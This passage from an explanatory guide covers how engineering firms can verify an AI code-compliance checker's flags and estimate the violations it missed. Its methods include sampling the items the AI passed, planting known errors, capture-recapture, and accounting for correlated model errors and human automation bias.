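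Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it can look good when violations are rare. The AI in the clinic example is 95.2 per cent accurate, although about half of its flags are wrong. A tool that marked all 1,000 checks as compliant would be 95 per cent accurate. CivCheck's 92 per cent accuracy therefore doesn't show how many of its flags a reviewer would have to dismiss, or how many violations it missed.

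The City of Seattle notes that accuracy improved during the test as the vendor calibrated the tool, so a new user may see lower accuracy at first. The city recommended a further pilot only for completeness screening, which it expects to have the larger effect on permitting times.

Other research does report precision and recall, but for easier tasks such as finding components on a plan, which is only the first step in checking whether they comply. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) reports a recall of 1.000 and a precision of at least 0.964 for each of walls, braces and openings on structural framing plans.

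A firm can measure precision on its own projects with almost no extra work, since verifying the flags already shows which ones are right. It should record precision separately for each rule.

### Ordering and grouping the flags

The engineer should first check the flags that would matter most if they were right, such as those about escape routes, fire separation and structural strength. Flags that could force a change to the layout come next, because other designers may already be working from it. Minor flags, such as a sign at the wrong height, can wait. The engineer should assign these priorities to the rules before the AI runs, since the AI's own severity labels may also be wrong.

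Within each priority, grouping the flags by rule saves time because the engineer can read the clause and its exceptions once, then check each flagged element against them. Repeated flags can also have a single source. If a typical bathroom detail shows a grab bar at the wrong height, the AI may flag it in every bathroom, and correcting the detail will fix them all.

Some types of reported violation can be much less reliable than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined flags that AI systems raised on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of flags were false alarms. But a panel judged 30 per cent of the mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67 per cent of those in machine learning to be clearly false, compared with 3 per cent of flags about general issues. A firm that looked only at the overall figure would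 trust the mathematics flags too much.

After several false alarms, an engineer may be tempted to dismiss the remaining flags in a group. Suppose 12 flags concern the same rule and only one identifies a real violation. An engineer who opens three at random has a 75 per cent chance of seeing only false alarms. Closing the other nine would then discard the real violation.

When the first few violations the AI flags turn out to be wrong, it is safer to find out why and test the others for the same cause than to dismiss the rest. Suppose the AI flags 12 wheelchair turning spaces as too small because it used the 67-inch circle from the 2017 accessibility standard, but the adopted code refers to the 2009 edition, which requires 60 inches. The engineer compares each space with 60 inches, which takes a few seconds per flag. Eleven comply, but one measures 58 inches, so it is still a violation even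 though the AI gave the wrong limit.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found many cases of this kind when language models judged whether answers agreed with their source documents. The researchers had prepared false claims and counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer avoided the prepared claim. People then re-examined 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22, the model had caught a different, real error. Two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was definitely a false alarm. The sample is small and does not involve building codes, but an engineer who finds a mistake in the AI's reasoning should still compare the element with the correct rule before closing the flag.

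### What practitioners say about validating AI output

Verification can take up much of the time that an AI tool was supposed to save. Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten software requirements engineers from regulated industries such as aerospace, medical devices and energy for *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*. The engineers had all used AI tools to turn written requirements into diagrams of a system's parts and the messages between them, but three of the ten had since stopped.

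Participants from every industry described extensive manual validation. One had planned two weeks for the design phase of a telecommunications project, but it took nearly six because of validation. Another said the team spent more time double-checking the output than it would have doing the work by hand. Some organisations added a formal validation phase to their project plans.

Several participants used a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the part of the design that satisfies it. A requirement with no link reveals an omission, which is useful because the tools often left things out without warning. One team found that a diagram lacked messages between a car's braking system and its central controller. For a medical device, a tool had assumed a default waiting time before an alert escalated.

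The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. Shah and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn and relied on their recollections of how long the work took. The tools in the study also produced designs, whereas a compliance flag gives the engineer a particular place to start checking. This evidence doesn't give a firm good reason to expect that verifying flags will triple its schedule.

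Shah and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to the tools' failure to explain their output. Participants most wanted automatic links from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. Such links would make it quicker to check what is in the diagram, but unlike a traceability matrix, they wouldn't reveal the missing braking messages, because a missing element has no link.

### Release gates and records

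A firm can stop people from issuing drawings while flags are open. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, built a similar block into a system that writes assembly manuals. Software takes the parts, quantities and bolt torques from a product model and works out the order of assembly, and a language model writes one sentence per step. Simple rules and another call to a language model then raise flags. The system blocks PDF export of the manual until a reviewer has resolved every required flag.

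D'Souza and colleagues report one run, on a built-in example with six parts. One rule adds a warning to disconnect the power whenever a part's name contains a word such as "motor". It correctly added the warning to the motor, but also wrongly added it to the motor bracket. The language model's review raised no further flags. The reviewer cleared the required flags, but the false warning was still on the bracket's page in the exported manual.

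The gate blocks export until somebody has marked each required flag as resolved. It doesn't ensure that this person opened the evidence or decided correctly, and it has no effect on errors that nobody flagged. The reviewer can also edit the text and reorder the steps after the automated checks have run, which can introduce a new error just before export. In the clinic example, the same gate would allow export once the engineer had closed all 78 flags, even though the 10 missed violations would still be in the drawings.

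A firm can make the gate stricter. The software could refuse to close a flag until the engineer has entered the clause, an independently measured value and a reason. It could keep undecided flags open, and require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag about structure or escape. It could also close the gate again if a sheet changes after verification. These measures make careless approval harder, but an engineer in a hurry can still enter the AI's number as the measured value.

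The entries also serve as a record of the verification. The Legal 500 recommends recording what the AI contributed, what test the reviewer applied, the source, who verified it and the result. One participant in Shah and colleagues' interviews kept a similar log of problems and their resolution, which was useful in audits and for improving the firm's guidelines.

Records become even more useful when the firm runs the AI again on revised drawings. Suppose the designers correct all 40 confirmed violations and introduce no new ones, leaving only the 10 that the AI missed. If the AI makes the same mistakes again, every flag in the new report will be a false alarm, and the engineer will have closed most of them already. Software can match the new flags to the old records and set aside those where nothing has changed. The engineer should reopen a closed flag if anything in its record has changed,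 including the lower fan control that made the higher one acceptable.

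## How to look for violations the AI missed

An engineer who verifies all 78 flags on the clinic drawings will confirm 40 violations and learn nothing about the 10 that the AI missed. If the AI had missed 100, the list of flags would be the same. The engineer can't calculate recall from the flags alone, because recall depends on the total number of violations.

To estimate that total, the engineer needs evidence beyond what the AI flagged. The engineer can check some of the items the AI passed, run the AI on drawings with known errors, or have someone who hasn't seen the AI's findings do a second review.

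### Sampling the passes

The most direct method is to pick some passes at random and decide each one from the rule and the drawing, without using the AI's result. The engineer should select them from the full list of expected checks, so that the sample can include elements the AI left out of its report. Checking the passes on one convenient sheet doesn't give a random sample, so the arithmetic below doesn't apply.

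A random sample of 100 of the 922 passes has a probability of 822 ÷ 922, or about 0.892, of leaving out any particular missed violation. The probability that it leaves out all 10 is about 0.892¹⁰, or 0.32, so it includes at least one about 68 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the engineer would spend more than eight hours and find none of them.

If the sample contains no misses, the engineer can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If a share *p* of the passes are misses, a random sample of *n* passes contains none with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing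 a particular complication. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. If 20 pages contain no typos, probably fewer than 15 per cent of all the pages contain one.

| Passes opened | Hours at five minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of 10 misses | 95% upper limit if none turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 43% | 6% |
| 100 | 8 | 68% | 3% |
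| 200 | 17 | 91% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 25 | 98% | 1% |

A limit of 3 per cent still allows about 28 misses among 922 passes. The rule of three assumes a very large set, so it slightly overestimates the limit here. An exact calculation allows 25 misses after a clean sample of 100, and about 240 clean passes are enough for a limit of 1 per cent.

Lawyers in the United States use the same method on a larger scale. When software selects the documents that one side must hand over, reviewers may read a random sample of those it left out. The law firm Hunton's article *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* calls this an elusion test and describes a court ruling that it was a reasonable and proportional way to look for missed documents. In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, according to the case text on FindLaw, reviewers sampled 2,397 of 590,706 documents and found two that the search had missed.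 That rate suggests about 490 missed documents in total, but because the sample contained only two, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 60 to 1,800.

A low rate of misses can hide poor recall. In the clinic example, only 1.1 per cent of the passes are misses, yet the AI missed 20 per cent of the violations. The engineer should therefore convert the result:

estimated recall = confirmed violations ÷ (confirmed violations + estimated misses)

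If a checker spends a day on a sample of 100 and finds no misses, the upper limit is still 28 missed violations. The AI found 40, so it may have caught only 40 of 68, or 59 per cent.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the unselected documents can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed ones too. In a design check, for example, the engineer may have closed a real violation as a false alarm, so a second person should review some of the dismissed flags. The calculations also assume that whoever checks an item the AI passed will recognise any violation in it. If that person overlooks one violation in five, the chance of finding a miss in a sample of 100 falls from 68 to about 60 per cent.

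### Sampling more heavily where a miss would do most harm

A simple random sample is as likely to include a given pass for a sign as one for an escape door. Suppose 122 of the clinic's passes concern escape, fire separation or structure, and two of the 10 misses are among them. A proportional sample of 100 would include only 13 of these passes. The engineer could instead check 60 of the 122 and 40 of the other 800.

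| | Proportional sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Critical passes opened | 13 of 122 | 60 of 122 |
| Other passes opened | 87 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance of finding a critical miss | 20% | 74% |
| Chance of finding another miss | 60% | 34% |

The engineer has to allow for the uneven sampling when estimating the total number of misses. Each miss found among the critical passes counts as about two (122 ÷ 60), and each one among the others counts as 20 (800 ÷ 40). Dividing the raw number of misses by 100 would give the wrong rate.

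The weighted sample also gives a looser limit on misses across the whole set. If neither group yields a miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 per cent among the critical passes, or 6 misses, and 7.5 per cent among the others, or 60. The total is 66, compared with 28 for the simple sample. This total is too pessimistic, because both groups are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. Reporting the two limits separately is better, since the engineer chose the weighted sample to learn about the critical checks.

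### Planting known errors

Another way to measure recall is to put violations into a copy of the drawings and count how many the AI flags. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues trace the idea in software to Harlan Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, 2001). If the testers find most of the artificial defects, they have probably found a similar share of the real ones.

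Suppose a colleague plants 20 violations in the clinic drawings and the AI flags 16. The estimated recall is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 94 per cent. Dividing the 40 confirmed violations by these figures gives:

| Recall | Estimated violations | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (upper end) | 43 | 3 |
| 80% (estimate) | 50 | 10 |
| 56% (lower end) | 71 | 31 |

With 100 planted errors and 80 found, the interval for the detection rate narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent, which implies 6 to 16 real misses. Planting errors therefore gives a rough estimate unless the firm plants many, and it doesn't locate the real misses. But the firm can reuse the same planted errors whenever the vendor changes the model.

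The estimate holds only if the AI finds planted errors about as often as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by John Musa and others that artificial defects are much easier to find, which would make recall look too high. But in a set of test programs, Andrews (2005) found that faults people had inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Faults that software generated by making small, systematic changes to the code resembled the real faults. The bias can therefore go either way, so an engineer can't correct for it by assuming that planted errors are always easier to find.

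Real errors from earlier projects are better for planting than invented ones. For two of the NASA documents that Briand and colleagues used, researchers reinserted defects that had surfaced later in development. An engineering firm can do the same with errors revealed by permit comments and contractors' questions. Those records leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the planted set may contain too few of the errors that are hardest to find.

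The mix of planted errors matters as much as their source. If all 20 are wrong numbers in schedules, the AI may find nearly all of them and still fail on notes whose lines it must trace across a drawing. The models in *AEC-Bench* almost always failed on such notes. The planted errors should cover each important kind of check, and the firm should report recall separately for kinds on which the AI performs differently.

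The edits also need to look like ordinary drafting. When Mankodiya and colleagues planted errors in callouts, experts changed the text but left the line and surrounding geometry in place, using an editing tool that preserved the look of the sheet. A planted violation should be consistent across sheets. If the person planting it narrows a door on the plan but leaves the old width in the schedule, the AI may flag the mismatch without comparing the width with the code.

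Removing the errors afterwards is a safety matter. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of course notes, quotes a warning from a standard software-engineering guide that "inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". A planted error on an issued drawing could end up in the building, so the firm should take these precautions:

- plant errors only in a marked copy, stored away from the live project;
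- log the sheet, location, original value and planted value of each one;
- never copy a sheet from the test set back into the project, even to save a useful correction;
- delete the copy after the test, and compare the live drawings with the last clean revision before issue.

The scorer should count a planted error as found only if the AI flags the right element for the right reason. For example, if the AI flags a different fault in the same door, that doesn't show it detected the planted one.

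### Comparing two independent reviews

If two reviewers search the same document separately, they can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many errors it contains. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. An error that both reviewers find corresponds to a marked animal in the second catch.

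Briand and colleagues credit S. L. Basin with applying this idea to two software testers in 1973. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, it was first applied in 1992 to software inspection, in which people read a document to find defects. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs had reviewers search design documents separately before they met. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the team could only ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible.

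In the clinic example, the AI finds 40 real violations. Suppose an engineer reviews the same drawings without seeing the AI's findings and finds 35, of which the AI also found 28.

| | Engineer found it | Engineer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 28 | 12 |
| AI missed it | 7 | Unknown |

The AI found 28 of the engineer's 35 violations, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the others, its 40 violations are 80 per cent of the total. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is:

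estimated total = (found by the AI × found by the engineer) ÷ found by both

This gives 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50. Together the two reviews found 47 different violations, so both missed an estimated three. Only confirmed violations belong in the calculation, because false alarms would inflate the total.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same hard cases. If the drawings contained 10 more violations that neither the AI nor the engineer could see, the three counts would still be 40, 35 and 28, and the formula would give 50 instead of the true total of 60.

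El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) measured this effect by simulation in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. Two equally able simulated inspectors checked a document with 30 defects, and each inspection was repeated 1,000 times. In one set of conditions, each inspector had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one. The results below use Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result so that it still gives an answer when the inspectors find no defects in common.

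| Hard defects among the 30 | Median error of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10 | −27% |
| 20 | −53% |

Tests with people gave a similar result. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each inspected by six to eight professionals at NASA. They formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors and compared the estimates based on each team's findings with the true number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no method met their accuracy criteria with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimation and propose separating defects into groups to reduce it.

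An engineer can try this by separating checks that depend on text from those that depend on reading the drawing. Suppose the AI finds 36 violations in the text-based checks and the engineer finds 27, with 26 in common, which gives an estimate of about 37. In the visual checks, the AI finds 4 and the engineer 8, with 2 in common, which gives 16. The estimated total rises from 50 with the checks combined to 53 with them separated, and nearly all the violations still missing are in the visual checks. The visual estimate is imprecise because it relies on only two shared violations, but it suggests where to look next.

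An estimate that is probably too low can still be a reason to keep looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. If the estimate is 15 remaining violations, the engineer has good reason to review the drawings again, but if it is three, there could still be many more.

A second review of all 1,000 checks takes 83 hours and means doing the whole job by hand, which limits how often a firm can use this method. It makes most sense during a trial of a new tool, or on a project where a second engineer must review the design anyway.

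### Does a second AI model count as independent?

A second AI model would be much cheaper than a second engineer, but research suggests that it would often miss the same violations as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

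Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent reviewers:

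effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent reviewers on the main set of questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, which suggests that people differ from each other more than models do.

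A test on legal rules is closer to code checking. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

None of these studies used engineering drawings, so their correlations may not carry over exactly. But even a somewhat lower correlation would make a capture-recapture estimate misleading. Suppose two models each find 40 of the clinic's 50 violations. If their errors were independent, both would find the same 32, and the formula would correctly give 50. With a correlation of 0.5, both would find the same 36, and the formula would give 40 × 40 ÷ 36, or about 44. The models would have found 44 different violations between them, so the engineer would conclude that almost none were left,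 when there were six.

A second model can still find violations that the first one missed. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions. An engineer looking for misses should therefore check any violation that either model flags instead of taking a vote, though this brings more false alarms. The engineer can't treat agreement between the models as evidence that a pass is correct.

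Using a very different second model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, freely available ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A rule engine that measures the building model is a better second check for the rules it covers, because it doesn't read the drawing the way a language model does. A person is probably the most independent check for the remaining rules, although people and models may both have trouble with a faint scan or a crowded sheet. Nobody seems to have measured how much human and model errors overlap on compliance checks.

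### What to do when a miss turns up

Suppose the engineer's sample of 100 passes includes door D17, which the schedule lists with a 32-inch leaf. The AI passed it, although its clear width is less than the required 32 inches. Correcting only D17 would leave any other doors with the same fault uncorrected.

1. **Find out which step failed.** The AI may have used the wrong edition, misread a value, attached it to the wrong element, overlooked an exception or left the element out. For D17, it read the schedule correctly but mistook leaf width for clear width.
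2. **Define the kind of error.** Include every check that the same cause could affect. Here that means all the door-width checks, and any other rule for which the AI took a clear width from the schedule.
3. **Check every item of that kind by hand.** The clinic has 60 doors, so the width checks take about five hours. If three other doors have the same fault, this finds all of them, whereas another random sample of 100 passes would probably find none.
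4. **Look beyond the project.** If the firm used the same version of the tool elsewhere, the same kind of error may be in those drawings too, including sets that an engineer has already sealed.
5. **Draw a new sample from the remaining passes.** The engineer can't remove the doors from the old sample and call the rest clean. Anyone who removed each kind of error as it appeared would always end up with a clean sample.

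If a miss has no apparent cause, as when the AI misreads a single clear number, the engineer should use it to estimate the general error rate. One miss in a sample of 100 suggests about nine among the 922 passes, but the 95 per cent interval extends to about 50. This estimate is too uncertain to justify stopping, so the engineer should enlarge the sample, starting with passes that depend on the same sheet or the same style of lettering.

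Once the engineer knows the cause, the firm can add errors of that kind to its planted set. If the vendor later claims to have fixed the problem, the firm can plant 20 doors with leaves that are too narrow and see how many the new version flags. Even if it flags all 20, it could still miss up to about 15 per cent of such doors, by the rule of three.

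## How reliable human checkers are and what makes them better

Checking the AI's flags and a sample of its passes only works if the engineer can recognise a violation when looking at it. People often miss violations, and seeing a wrong AI verdict can make them worse at spotting them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did moderately better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but slightly worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (by 0.23). According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, the combination beat people alone in 85 per cent of the studies and lost to the better of the two mainly in decision-making tasks.

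Both results can hold for the same tool. Suppose an engineer alone finds 60 per cent of violations, the AI alone finds 80 per cent, and the engineer using the AI finds 75 per cent. The engineer does better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, perhaps because the engineer dismissed some of its correct flags. MIT Sloan, where the research took place, notes that combinations were most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperform the AI alone. Following the line from a note across a crowded drawing is probably one of these tasks.

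*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that such experiments rarely let people learn from feedback, so participants can't find out when to overrule the AI. Engineers do get this feedback when they verify what the AI flags, but they get much less about what it passes, because a missed violation may not be found until construction, if at all.

### Engineers checking structural calculations

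The research on engineers who check designs is old and fairly thin. Stewart and Melchers (1985), in *Human error in structural reliability IV*, planted several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave the calculations to practising structural engineers to check. They examined how detection varied with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent. The results suggested that the formulas earlier researchers had proposed for these relations were too simple.

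In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) covered three kinds of check. Their data on self-checking came from undergraduates' exam answers. They surveyed practising engineers about detailed checking by a second engineer and about overview checking, in which an engineer judges a design without repeating the calculations. They described the results as preliminary.

*Decision model for overview checking of engineering designs* reports a survey in which engineers judged whether a structural design was undersized, correct or oversized. Experience didn't affect whether they correctly judged a design to be safe, though it seemed to help them choose economical designs. A firm therefore can't assume that a quick look by its most senior engineer will catch an unsafe design.

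Simulations suggest which errors such a look would miss. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) modelled the design of a concrete beam as 11 steps, using error rates from surveys and earlier research. For example, the simulated designer misread a table 1.26 per cent of the time and a chart 2 per cent of the time. The designer reworked any result that fell outside a reasonable range.

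| Type of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before reworking | After reworking |
|---|---|---|
| Six-step calculation | 78 | 6 |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 |
| Choosing the right bars from a table | 12 | 12 |

A slip in a calculation often gives an absurd answer, while a value from the wrong row of a table usually looks plausible. The exact reductions depend on what Stewart assumed a designer would find reasonable, but plausible errors can also get through a compliance check. If the AI reads a control height of 52 inches as 42, an engineer who asks only whether the number looks sensible will accept it.

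A second checker helps in simulations too. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete frame. The share of error-free designs rose from 78 per cent with no checking to 85 per cent with self-checking, and to 89 per cent when a superior also checked the result. They warn that their error probabilities are subjective, so the figures are useful only for comparing processes.

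*Error control in member design* simulated the design of a steel rafter and found that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate structural failures from human error. The most effective checks had an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9. If efficiency means the share of errors a check finds, two independent checks would miss 16 per cent of errors at an efficiency of 0.6 and 1 per cent at 0.9. Two engineers who trust the same AI verdict aren't checking independently, so they would miss more.

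### Reading speed and the amount read

Software researchers have measured checking more often, because developers routinely log the defects they find. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, reviewing their own work and recording their time and defects. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects. The effect of review speed remained after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability.

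*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports a similar figure from training courses in the same method, where design reviews found 53 per cent of the defects introduced during design. These percentages may be a little high because they leave out defects that were never discovered.

A company that sells code-review software has published more specific limits. Its study, described in CMCrossroads' *Largest case study code reviews ever*, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and going slower than 500 lines an hour. On his blog, Conley quotes the study's finding that reviewers who exceeded 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases, and he describes a drop in detection after about an hour. But the study measured defects found per line, not the share of existing defects found, and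 some large changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

NASA's records give a less clear result. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 team inspections of requirements, designs, code and other documents from 81 projects. They compared inspections that followed NASA's recommended limits with those that didn't.

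| Limit | Average defects found within the limit | Average defects found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour, before 1995 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| Pages per hour, 1995 onwards | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Meeting shorter than two hours, all years | 7.1 | 23.6 |

In the older inspections, teams that read at the recommended speed tended to find more defects, but speed made no clear difference in the newer ones. Teams also found more defects in longer meetings, which seems to contradict the advice to keep sessions short. However, only 36 inspections exceeded two hours, and some may have been spread over several meetings. Teams may also have met for longer because a document had more defects. In short meetings, they found fewer defects per page but more per hour of work.

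These limits don't translate directly to drawings, because a sheet has no equivalent of a line of code. A software reviewer also has to look for anything wrong in a document, while an engineer deciding one check already knows which rule and which element to look at. The engineer should therefore catch a larger share of errors, but will still miss some.

### Accepting a wrong verdict

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this effect by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first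 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a bad suggestion, although they had the image in front of them. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, much higher than the 1.1 per cent rate of wrong passes in the clinic example.

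A clear door width is easier to verify than a BI-RADS rating, so an engineer who actually measures the door should be less likely to defer to the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, supports this, noting that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify and that explanations don't consistently help. On a drawing set, the risk of deference is therefore probably greatest for checks that require several sheets.

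### Missing violations because they are rare

People are also more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task that resembles searching X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Someone who keeps finding nothing tends to give up each search sooner.

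The clinic's flags and passes are close to the two ends of that range. About half of the flags are real violations, so the engineer who verifies them expects to find something. Only 10 of the 922 passes, or about one in 92, are missed violations, so an engineer who was alert while checking the flags may be careless with the passes later the same day.

The volunteers searched pictures and didn't measure anything, so their miss rates can't be used as estimates for engineers. The effect is probably strongest when an engineer scans a sheet for anything wrong, and weaker when the engineer has to report the width of a particular door.

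### Trials of professionals reviewing AI output

There seems to be no published trial of engineers reviewing a language model's compliance findings. The closest evidence comes mostly from studies of doctors. Their decisions differ from compliance checks, but like engineers, they remain responsible for work an AI helped produce.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, yet 75 per cent considered the drafts safe, so a checker's confidence in an output is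 a poor substitute for testing it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

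Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It suggests that 20 hours of training don't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. The model's age matters little here because the researchers chose the errors.

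Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

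The doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. On drawings, the models behind the warning may make the same error, and a green light on a missed violation could make the checker less careful.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29 per cent of those off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four. Missing small errors is a particular problem in code checking, because a control one inch too high is still a violation.

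Other studies are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists assessed patients with and without a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. But the 6.5 per cent would not include errors that no cardiologist noticed, whereas researchers who plant errors know how many there are.

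*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes written by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors caught.

Field data from Kenya show both harm and benefit from AI advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in 2024. The system made harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. In 118 other encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version did not. The review was retrospective, so it can't establish why clinicians accepted a harmful recommendation.

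### Disagreement about the evidence

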